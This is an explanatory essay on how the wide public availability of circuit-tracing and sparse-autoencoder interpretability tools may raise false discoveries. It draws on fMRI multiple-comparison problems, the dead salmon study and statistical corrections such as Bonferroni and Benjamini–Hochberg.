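# False discovery risks as interpretability tools spread to many independent users

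## What interpretability tools report and what counts as a false discovery

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input, and the parameters that produce them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and compares inputs with outputs. Tools for tracing which internal parts of a language model contributed to an answer are now free, and anyone can run some of them in a web browser. It is easy to read the diagrams they produce as explanations, and some of those explanations will be false. Brain imaging had a similar problem earlier, when software for analysing scans became cheap and spread to many laboratories.

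### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training and gone straight from Dallas to Austin. Both routes produce the same word, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model took. To explain the completion mechanistically, a researcher has to identify the intermediate steps that took place inside the model and show that the answer depended on them.

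Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It breaks text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers use collections of neurons to process the information at each position. Lindsey and colleagues describe neurons as typically performing several unrelated functions, so they look for concepts such as "Texas" in features rather than single neurons. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that researchers take to stand for one concept. Barez and colleagues also require that the feature's activation predicts the concept and that changing the activation alters the behaviour associated with the concept.

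A common way to find features is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. In its basic form the SAE minimises, on average over a large body of text,

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the list of activations, z the strengths of the features, D(z) the attempt to rebuild h from those features, and λ the price of using them. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most features at zero. Meaning appears nowhere in the formula. It enters later, when a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label.

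A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it approximates the output an MLP layer computes from its input. Lindsey and colleagues trained a version with 30 million features and replaced Haiku's MLP layers with it, calling the result a "replacement model". They used this model to compute an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

The labels in such a graph can leave out much of what the features do. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) lists some features from a graph of nearly the same Dallas prompt. One fires on mentions of Texas and its towns and pushes the output towards "Texas" and "TX". Another fires on "capital" in passages about loans and raising money, although the question concerns geography. A third, labelled "say capital city", responds to small words such as "in" and "from" before a place name, and promotes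 Washington, Beijing and Canberra. *ADAG* (2026), which presents an automatic method for describing attribution graphs, divides its Dallas–Austin example into clusters with names such as "state capital names" and "Oklahoma City Tulsa".

Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand and got a simple account of how the model produces "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both the Texas features and the capital-name features then activate features that promote "Austin". There is also a shortcut from the Dallas features to the "Austin" features that skips Texas.

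All of this describes the replacement model, so for Haiku itself it is a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. Their first test was a stronger version of ablation, in which a researcher removes a component's activation to see whether the output changes. Instead of removing the features' activations, they set them to a negative multiple of their normal value. When they suppressed the Dallas features this way, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Another test resembled patching, in which a researcher swaps in an activation from a different input. They ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which features represented California, and activated those features in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas ones. The model answered "Sacramento". This is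 good evidence for the two-step account, because swapping features that played no part in the answer would probably not have produced the correct capital of another state.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it runs on activations from a different, corrupted input. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's behaviour matches the full model's. Few circuits do well on all three measures, and Barez and colleagues say that circuits usually explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their published cases as successes from a biased sample.

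### Voxels and features

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. Active neurons use more energy, and oxygen-rich blood flows in to supply them. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) describes the signal as an indirect measure of neural activity. The signal peaks five to six seconds after a stimulus and returns to baseline after about twelve. A typical study compares the signal during a task with the signal during rest, or during a second task that differs only in the ability being studied.

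The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small boxes of tissue. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* (2004) likens a voxel to a grain of rice and says a typical brain contains about 150,000 of them. Analysis software then tests each voxel separately for a link between its signal and the task, a procedure that *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* calls the gold standard of fMRI research.

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both search in this way because they can record thousands of parts at once but seldom know beforehand which ones matter to the behaviour they are studying. They run the same test on every voxel or feature and keep those that stand out. Interpretability researchers have the large advantage that they can switch off any component of a model and run the same input again. Neuroscientists have the advantage that an fMRI analysis measures how likely each voxel's result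 would be by chance, whereas an attribution graph ranks features by influence and omits the weak ones without giving an error rate.

### Error rates across many tests

The usual measure of chance is the p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it using a test statistic, a number that summarises how far the data lie from what the analyst's assumptions predict. The p-value is the probability that this number would have been at least as large as it was if every assumption were correct, including the assumption that there is no effect. It is not the probability that the effect is absent. Another assumption is that nobody chose the result for presentation because its p-value was small, so an analyst who runs twenty tests and reports only the one with the smallest p-value violates it.

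By convention, many researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A significant result where no effect exists is a false positive. Power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect, and researchers planning a study commonly aim for 80%.

At a significance threshold of 0.05, a test of a non-existent effect has a 5% chance of a false positive. Ten such tests, if independent, have a 40% chance of at least one, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40. Statisticians call the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests the family-wise error rate. In a brain scan analysed without correction for multiple tests, this rate is close to 100%. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* gives the example of 100,000 voxels with no real effect, of which 5,000 will appear active by chance.

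An analyst can bring the family-wise rate back to 5% by requiring much stronger evidence for each voxel, but will then miss many real effects. The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false, is a more lenient target. *A meta-analysis of sex differences in human brain structure* says that controlling this rate instead gives more power but also more false positives. At a false discovery rate of 5%, a map of 1,000 voxels reported as active would contain about 50 false ones on average.

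Colquhoun (2014) applied the same idea to single tests over a scientist's career in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. At 80% power, it detects 80 of the true ones. At a threshold of 0.05, each false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing, which adds 45 false positives from the other 900, so 36% of the laboratory's 125 discoveries are false. If half the hypotheses were true, the figure would be about 6%. Colquhoun later wrote, in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, that "false-positive rate" might have been a better name, because readers confused this calculation with corrections for multiple tests. In both settings, the false discovery rate is the number of false findings divided by the number of all findings.

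### Four ways a mechanistic claim can be wrong

Chance is only one source of false discoveries about models. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a paper named after a scan of a dead fish that showed "active" voxels, treat an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the original. Some of the questions concern what the network outputs, and others what it would output if someone changed an internal component. The score of an explanation e is its average error,

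L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The lower the score, the better the explanation. They distinguish four kinds of failure, and the Dallas prompt can illustrate each.

- Estimation error arises because researchers measure the score on limited data and with particular settings. Example: a "Texas circuit" gains and loses components when the researcher draws a new sample of prompts.
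- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. Example: a researcher allows only separate, straight-line features, while the model encodes location along a curve.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Example: if the Texas route and the memorised shortcut could each produce "Austin" unaided, a circuit containing either one would reproduce the answer.
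- A mismatch between measurement and claim means that the researcher measured something other than what the claim is about. Example: a simple classifier reads "Texas" off the activations, and the researcher concludes that the model uses that information.

The mismatch also occurs in brain imaging. fMRI measures blood oxygenation, but researchers usually use it to make claims about neural activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) report in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* that the fMRI signal can move in the opposite direction to the brain's use of oxygen.

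Larger samples and corrections for multiple tests address estimation error. They do little about non-identifiability, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deeper problem. If two explanations are equally good, more precise measurements will only confirm that they are.

A wrong attribution graph becomes a false discovery when someone reports it as the way the model works. It does little harm while it is treated as a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues offer these graphs as a source of hypotheses, and Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their demands.

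### More false claims, or a larger share of them

Wider access to the tools could raise the number of false claims, the share of claims that are false, or both. The number sets the workload of the people who check claims, while the share determines how much a reader should trust an unchecked claim.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the probability that a significant finding is true:

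(1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

Here R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers test, 1 − β is the power and α is the significance threshold. The formula does not include the number of tests. If twice as many people test hypotheses with the same R, power and threshold, they will produce twice as many false claims, but the share of claims that are false will stay the same.

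The share of false findings changes when something else changes along with the number of users. Newcomers may test weaker hunches, which lowers R. Bias may also change, which Ioannidis defines as the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as findings anyway. The share also depends on which results count as discoveries. When many teams test the same question, one will get a positive result by luck, and the share rises if people remember only that result. Ioannidis concluded that findings are less likely to be true in "hotter" fields with more teams.

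Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, replied that having this many teams can help, because extra teams expose false positives if readers wait until several independent studies agree. The table applies both sets of formulas to Colquhoun's example, with 80% power and a threshold of 0.05 throughout.

| Situation | True findings | False findings | Share false |
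|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true | 160 | 90 | 36% |
| As in the first row, plus 1,000 more with only 1% true | 88 | about 95 | 52% |
| As in the first row, with bias of 10% | 82 | about 131 | 61% |
| Ten teams test each of the 1,000; one positive result is enough | 100 | about 361 | 78% |
| Ten teams test each of the 1,000; three positive results are needed | 100 | about 10 | 9% |

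The last row depends on favourable conditions. Moonesinghe and colleagues calculate that when only one hypothesis in 10,000 is true, a finding with three positive results out of ten still has less than a 1% chance of being right. Their calculation also leaves out selective reporting. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree with Ioannidis that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but argue that his model gives studies, even combined ones, too little weight as evidence.

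In interpretability, the formulas can indicate whether the risk of false discovery rises or falls, but they cannot put a figure on it, because an attribution graph has no known threshold, power or prior odds. They also cover only errors of chance and reporting. If ten teams use the same kind of classifier to read "Texas" from the activations, all ten will succeed, but their agreement is no evidence that the model uses that information.

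## The public release of circuit tracing and who uses it

When Lindsey and colleagues published their Dallas graph in March 2025, there was no public software for making one. By mid-June, visitors to a free website had made almost 5,000 attribution graphs. The software automates most of the process, but the user makes several choices that affect what the finished graph seems to show.

### How the software builds a graph

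*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with an example about an invented organisation. A model given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" completed the acronym with "DAG".

To trace this answer, the software first replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders. A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder has features that read from one layer and contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Either way the copy is rough. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and the resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of their test prompts. (They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.)

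The software therefore corrects the copy separately for each prompt. It records and holds fixed the original model's attention patterns, which set how much each position in the text draws on the others. It also adds error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. With these corrections, the copy gives the same output as the original. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two compute the output in the same way.

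With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a multiplication:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight combines all the direct routes from feature s to feature t. If a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for saying "D", it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The total input to t is the sum of the contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error nodes, and it determines whether t becomes active. In the acronym example, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying the right initial in the right place, which in turn promote "DAG".

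Even a short prompt can produce millions of such links, so the software prunes the graph. It takes the size of each link, ignoring whether the link promotes or suppresses, and rescales the links into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled links, the total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A covers routes of one link, A² routes of two links, and so on. The software keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, up to a share of the total that the user can set.

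### What the user decides

A user begins by choosing a prompt, a model and a set of transcoders. The choice of transcoders can change how many steps the model appears to take. Ameisen and colleagues traced the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph contained a chain of seven links consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in the first layer. They found the cross-layer graph easier to read, but warn that its causal structure differs from the original model's.

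The pruning threshold determines how much of the graph the user sees. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph of another acronym prompt at four settings. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph explains, with pruned nodes counted as unexplained.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
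| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can take in 27 nodes quickly, but at that setting the graph leaves out a large part of the computation.

The remaining nodes need labels. Ameisen and colleagues generally trusted human labels more than automatic ones, though they also mislabeled many features themselves. When they studied addition, they could check labels based on text examples by plotting how a feature responded to every pair of two-digit numbers. One feature they had labeled as representing sums ending in 5 turned out to respond only when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9. Few other subjects allow such a complete check.

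On Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the browser version of the tool, a language model writes the labels users see first. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes how much these labels can vary. An older labelling method described feature 5943 in layer 21 of Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, as a mix of locations, political words and code. A newer method labelled it "cities". In a shared graph of the Dallas prompt, a feature with the same layer and number belongs to a group called "capital cities / say a capital city". Of the three descriptions, this one most supports the idea that the model has a separate step for naming capitals.

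Users also decide which features to merge into a box called a "supernode". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this and found no method that produced all the groupings they needed. Their supernode for Michael Jordan and other celebrities includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. They included this feature because it shared a relevant aspect with the other features on that prompt, and they left readers to judge whether such groupings were sensible.

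Finally, a user who tests the graph has to choose which features to change, how strongly and in which layers. In *circuit-tracer*, the paper that introduced the public software, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4, set the California features to ten times their original value, and applied the changes in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

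### The release and its users

Anthropic released the library on 29 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as part of the company's fellowship programme, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. In the announcement, Anthropic invited the public to look for interesting circuits and supplied some graphs it had not yet analysed.

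The release removed much of the preparation needed to find circuits of features. Hanna and colleagues explain that earlier software required users to build a dataset of prompts and define a measure of the behaviour, whereas circuit-tracer needs only one prompt. People who can program can run it on a free graphics processor through Google Colab, and everyone else can type a prompt into Neuronpedia. Lin says the graph appears a few seconds later and users can share it by copying its web address. The packaged version on PyPI, the public index of Python software, has default settings for everything except the prompt and the transcoders.

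Lin's figure of almost 5,000 graphs dates from 13 June 2025, about two weeks after the release. Neuronpedia had recently handled a record 100,000 automated requests in a day, but across all its tools. In August, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint post by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues at five organisations, put the total at over 7,000 graphs. Users therefore made more than 300 graphs a day in the first two weeks and about 40 a day in the next eight, so curiosity may have driven much of the early use. There seems to be no later public count. Neither figure measures how many people made the graphs, and both leave out graphs that researchers made on their own computers and never uploaded.

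In late November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed more than 40 models, over five terabytes of data and a search covering 50 million features and other vectors. In its latest post, Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced that the circuit tracer could now work with any model in the widely used Transformers library if the user wrote a short mapping for that model.

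Known users include research groups and newcomers. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for patterns in attribution graphs that predict mistakes in a model's written reasoning. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also processes images, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. Other groups have built on the software itself. For example, *CLT-Forge* (2026) uses circuit-tracer to compute graphs and adds its own interface for exploring them.

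In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe projects by individuals. Michael Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences and machine learning, wrote a tool that searches attribution graphs for recurring patterns of connection. Zach Goldfine, who was still taking a course in interpretability, built a system for repeating published studies on other models and used it to draft a replication of an Anthropic paper on six models. Lin and colleagues write that, with the latest AI models, starting a research project is often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They found the results hard to find and poorly organised, so they launched a public directory of tools, papers and replications.

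AI agents can now do parts of this work, which makes graphs even easier to produce. Checking a claim has probably become easier too, but a user can publish a graph without checking it.

### Graphs as hypotheses

The people who built these tools do not present a graph as a finished explanation. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue that a model's mechanisms are often too surprising to guess, so researchers need a way to look at the data with few assumptions before they know what to test. They compare this to cataloguing finches' beaks, which helped inspire the theory of evolution.

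This defence holds only if someone then tests the hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues found that a trained person could often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but validation could take longer. The library included interventions from the start, but Neuronpedia did not add them to its graph page until August 2025. Most of the graphs in the published counts were therefore made before users could test them on that page.

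*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates the new function on the Dallas prompt. When Lin suppressed the features for "capital", the model answered "Texas". When Lin suppressed the Texas features instead, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin called this "pretty strong evidence" for the two-step account but said it was not proof.

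Some interventions are much weaker evidence than this. In the procedure Lindsey and colleagues used, the software blocks a change's indirect effects until after a chosen layer. Any direct effects before that layer must agree with the graph, whatever the original model would have done, so their agreement does not confirm the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output, which do not have this problem.

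A single test can suggest an explanation that is too neat, and someone who stops there could easily report it as a discovery. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and suppressed the features that represented the final 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, which would fit the explanation that it had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have led the model to add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into such numbers.

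One safeguard is to settle the interpretation before seeing the result. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, although they did not preregister their hypotheses or compare them blind. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a stricter design by Hanna and Ameisen for studying whether models plan rhymes. Under that design, the planning hypothesis would fail unless the model represented the rhyming word before writing it and that representation affected which word it wrote.

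Even a well-tested graph covers only one prompt. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* calls these graphs "execution traces" and gives the example of 57 + 39. A graph can show how the model added those two numbers, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds in general. Lindsey and colleagues found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they investigated. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model hadn't planned the rhyme or their transcoder had missed the plan. Someone could therefore use the same graph to claim "this model planned this rhyme" or "language models plan their rhymes", but the first claim is much safer.

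On some prompts the graph misses the important part of the computation altogether. Ameisen and colleagues give three examples:

- They asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with three options, and it chose (B), 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but not to whatever had identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on attention, which the method takes as given. Lin and colleagues have since added a version for one small model that also traces attention.
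- They asked it to write malware, in deliberately garbled text, and it refused. Error nodes made up almost all of the graph over the garbled words, so they could not trace the cause of the refusal.
- Some behaviour depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. An ordinary graph shows only active features, so it would not reveal this.

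Transcoders can also lose the geometry of a model's representations. These limits help explain why Lindsey and colleagues, who built the method, found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of their prompts. They could recognise an uninformative graph and move on. A newcomer will meet such graphs at least as often but may not recognise them, because a graph looks much the same whether or not it captures the mechanism.

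Nobody appears to have measured how often users' claims are wrong. The available figures concern the accuracy of the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also found that the replacement model's predictions became much less accurate many layers after an intervention. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports median correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 for a related test on three image-generating models.

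These correlations suggest that graphs are useful guides to which experiments to run, but the correlations do not measure the proportion of published claims that are true. That proportion also depends on how users choose prompts, group features and decide what to report. Measuring it would require a sample of users' claims about models whose mechanisms researchers already knew. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* does something similar for the method itself. It applies circuit tracing to a number-comparison task in GPT-2 whose circuit other researchers had already described, but a single task is not enough to estimate an error rate.

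### When many teams ask the same question

Without a measured rate, a formula from Ioannidis's 2005 paper can at least show how selective reporting would affect a large group of users. Suppose that n teams independently test the same hypothesis and that it counts as a discovery if any one of them gets a positive result. The probability that the discovery is true is

R(1 − βⁿ) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ − Rβⁿ)

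where R is again the ratio of true to false hypotheses, α the significance threshold and β the chance that a team misses a real effect. All n teams miss a true hypothesis with probability βⁿ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − βⁿ. All n correctly reject a false hypothesis with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so at least one gets a false positive with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. The formula divides the true discoveries by all discoveries.

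The table uses R = 0.1, α = 0.05 and 80% power (β = 0.2), with 100 true hypotheses and 1,000 false ones.

| Teams per hypothesis | True discoveries | False discoveries | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| 2 | 96 | 98 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 226 | 31% |
| 10 | 100 | 401 | 20% |
| 20 | 100 | 642 | 13% |

Five teams find nearly all the true hypotheses, so further teams add almost only false positives. With enough teams, at least one would get a positive result for every hypothesis, and the share of discoveries that are true would fall to 9%, the same as picking hypotheses at random.

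The fall comes entirely from which results people report. If all ten teams publish every result, they produce 800 true positives and 500 false ones, so any one positive result still has a 62% chance of being right, as it did with a single team. Readers do much better if they wait for several teams to agree, as Moonesinghe and colleagues suggest. If they accept only hypotheses with at least five positive results out of ten, they will accept about 99 of the 100 true ones and have only about a 6% chance of accepting any of the 1,000 false ones. A hypothesis with one positive result and nine negative ones has less than a one in 700,000 chance of being true, but it looks like a discovery when the nine negative results stay private.

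The calculation assumes that the teams make independent errors, have the same power and threshold, and are free of other biases. Users of circuit-tracer only partly meet these assumptions. Two people who trace the same prompt with the same model, transcoders and settings will get essentially the same graph, so the second trace adds no new chance of error and no confirmation. New chances of error come from changing the prompt, the transcoders, the grouping or the strength of an intervention. One person who tries ten versions and shares the one that worked has selected results in the same way as ten teams. The ten attempts would have much in common, so the damage would probably be smaller than in the table.

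Neuronpedia makes it easy to share a graph, but its default menus list only some of them. In June 2025 the menus listed graphs from Anthropic's paper and the circuit-tracer repository, and users had to ask to have theirs included. A link to one graph also doesn't show how many other prompts and settings its author tried, which a reader would need to know to judge a claim about the circuit.

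## The dead salmon and explanations found in random networks

Researchers can check how readily a method produces false claims by using it on something that lacks the mechanism they are looking for. Neuroscientists did this by showing photographs to a dead salmon, and interpretability researchers do it with networks whose weights are random numbers. A positive result from a random network is harder to dismiss because the network, unlike the salmon, responds to its input, so its activations contain real information about the text.

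### A dead fish in a brain scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead 3.8-pound salmon with fMRI. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been experiencing. The photographs appeared in ten-second blocks, each followed by 12 seconds of rest. The number of photographs is 15 in the 2009 poster and 48 in the journal version. In an account that Stanford Law School quotes, Bennett says the idea of searching the salmon's scan for activity came up in early 2008, during work on a talk about multiple comparisons.

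They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. Many published studies used thresholds of this kind without any further correction. Of the 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and there was a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity. The journal version also reports a smaller cluster in the spinal column. (Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* gave the number of voxels as 130,000, but that is the poster's figure for a typical fMRI scan.)

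With 8,064 tests at a threshold of 0.001, chance alone would produce about eight active voxels. Finding sixteen is not surprising, because the software had blended each voxel's signal with those of its neighbours to reduce noise. Blending spreads a random fluctuation across several adjacent voxels, so false positives come in groups, and requiring three adjacent voxels gave little protection. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained active, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

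Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, concede that the salmon is evidence about one subject only. Most studies combine scans from many people. But a group analysis still tests every voxel, and they give an example of what can happen when researchers don't correct for those many tests. In the 1990s, two teams compared brain activity during true and false memories. One used an uncorrected threshold, found a few small regions in the temporal lobe and published them in a major journal. Miller's team found two small clusters elsewhere, in the frontal and parietal cortex. Neither cluster survived correction, and the team never published the study. Most later studies of the question also used uncorrected thresholds. They reported different patterns of activity and were difficult to replicate.

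Some researchers relied on a minimum cluster size instead of a correction, but the size needed to keep the family-wise error rate at 5% varies greatly between datasets. Bennett and colleagues cite two teams that calculated this size for their own data, with one needing 10 voxels and the other 81.

### Correcting for thousands of tests

The arithmetic is the same for a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a researcher has an SAE with 32,000 features and wants to know which of them respond to false statements. For each feature, the researcher compares its activation on a set of true statements with its activation on a set of false ones. If no feature has anything to do with falsehood, the expected number of chance hits is

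32,000 × 0.05 = 1,600 at p < 0.05

32,000 × 0.001 = 32 at p < 0.001

If the researcher read the labels of those 32 features, a few would probably seem to make sense. With the 30 million features that Lindsey and colleagues used for Haiku, the stricter threshold would give 30,000 chance hits. Skipping the p-values and keeping the ten features with the largest difference does not avoid the problem, because ten features will rank highest even if every difference is noise.

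The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. To keep the family-wise error rate at α across m tests, the researcher accepts a result only if

p ≤ α / m

When each of m tests uses a threshold of α/m, the chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual tests, which is at most m × α/m = α. This holds whether or not the tests are independent. For 32,000 features and α = 0.05, the threshold for each test is about 0.0000016.

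Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a more lenient procedure in 1995, which controls the false discovery rate. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with a limit that rises with the rank:

pᵢ ≤ (i / m) × q

where q is the false discovery rate the researcher will tolerate. The researcher finds the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and accepts that result and all those above it in the list. The table applies both procedures to ten invented p-values, with α and q at 0.05.

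| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Accept? | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | No | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | No | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.005 | No | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.005 | No | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.005 | No | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.005 | No | 0.040 | No |
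| 9 | 0.46 | 0.005 | No | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.005 | No | 0.050 | No |

Without a correction, seven of the ten results would count as significant. Bonferroni leaves two and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four. The result at rank 3 is slightly over its limit, but it still counts as significant under Benjamini–Hochberg because the result at rank 4 is within its limit. Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee on the false discovery rate holds for independent tests and some kinds of correlated ones.

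The salmon's brain had no real activity to find, so any list of reported voxels would have been 100% false. The two error rates are equal in that case, which is why both corrections left no significant voxels. The rates differ when some of the effects are real. Bennett and colleagues simulated an image of 10,000 pixels with a signal in 2,500 of them and noise everywhere. The table gives their results as numbers of pixels. The false-positive count in its first row is the average expected from a 5% threshold.

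| Method | Signal pixels found | False positives | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05, uncorrected | 2,000 | about 375 | about 16% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 1,350 | about 70 | 4.9% |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 400 | 0 | 0% |

The Bonferroni correction missed 84% of the signal. It is especially strict for brain scans because neighbouring voxels have similar values, so the tests partly repeat one another. Some neuroscientists opposed strong corrections because they feared losing real effects, and Bennett and colleagues do not insist on a particular threshold. They accept an uncorrected map if it is published with the corrected error rates. They do require that readers can tell how common false positives are likely to be. Someone who shares a list of SAE features could meet this requirement by stating how many features they tested and which of them survive a correction.

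Corrections of this kind work only if the p-values are accurate. A researcher can avoid some of the assumptions behind those p-values by repeating the whole analysis on data without the effect. Science News' *Trawling the brain* describes a study in which Bradley Schlaggar and colleagues found differences between men and women in 13 brain regions during a language task. When they reshuffled the participants into random mixed groups and ran the comparison again, they found differences in 14 regions.

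### Saliency maps from untrained networks

In AI, the best-known early check of this sort concerned saliency maps. A saliency map marks the parts of an input, often the pixels of an image, that mattered most to a model's output. For a model that computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

the simplest map is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), because each weight determines how much the output changes when its input changes. With different weights the map would be different too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether popular methods for image classifiers had this property.

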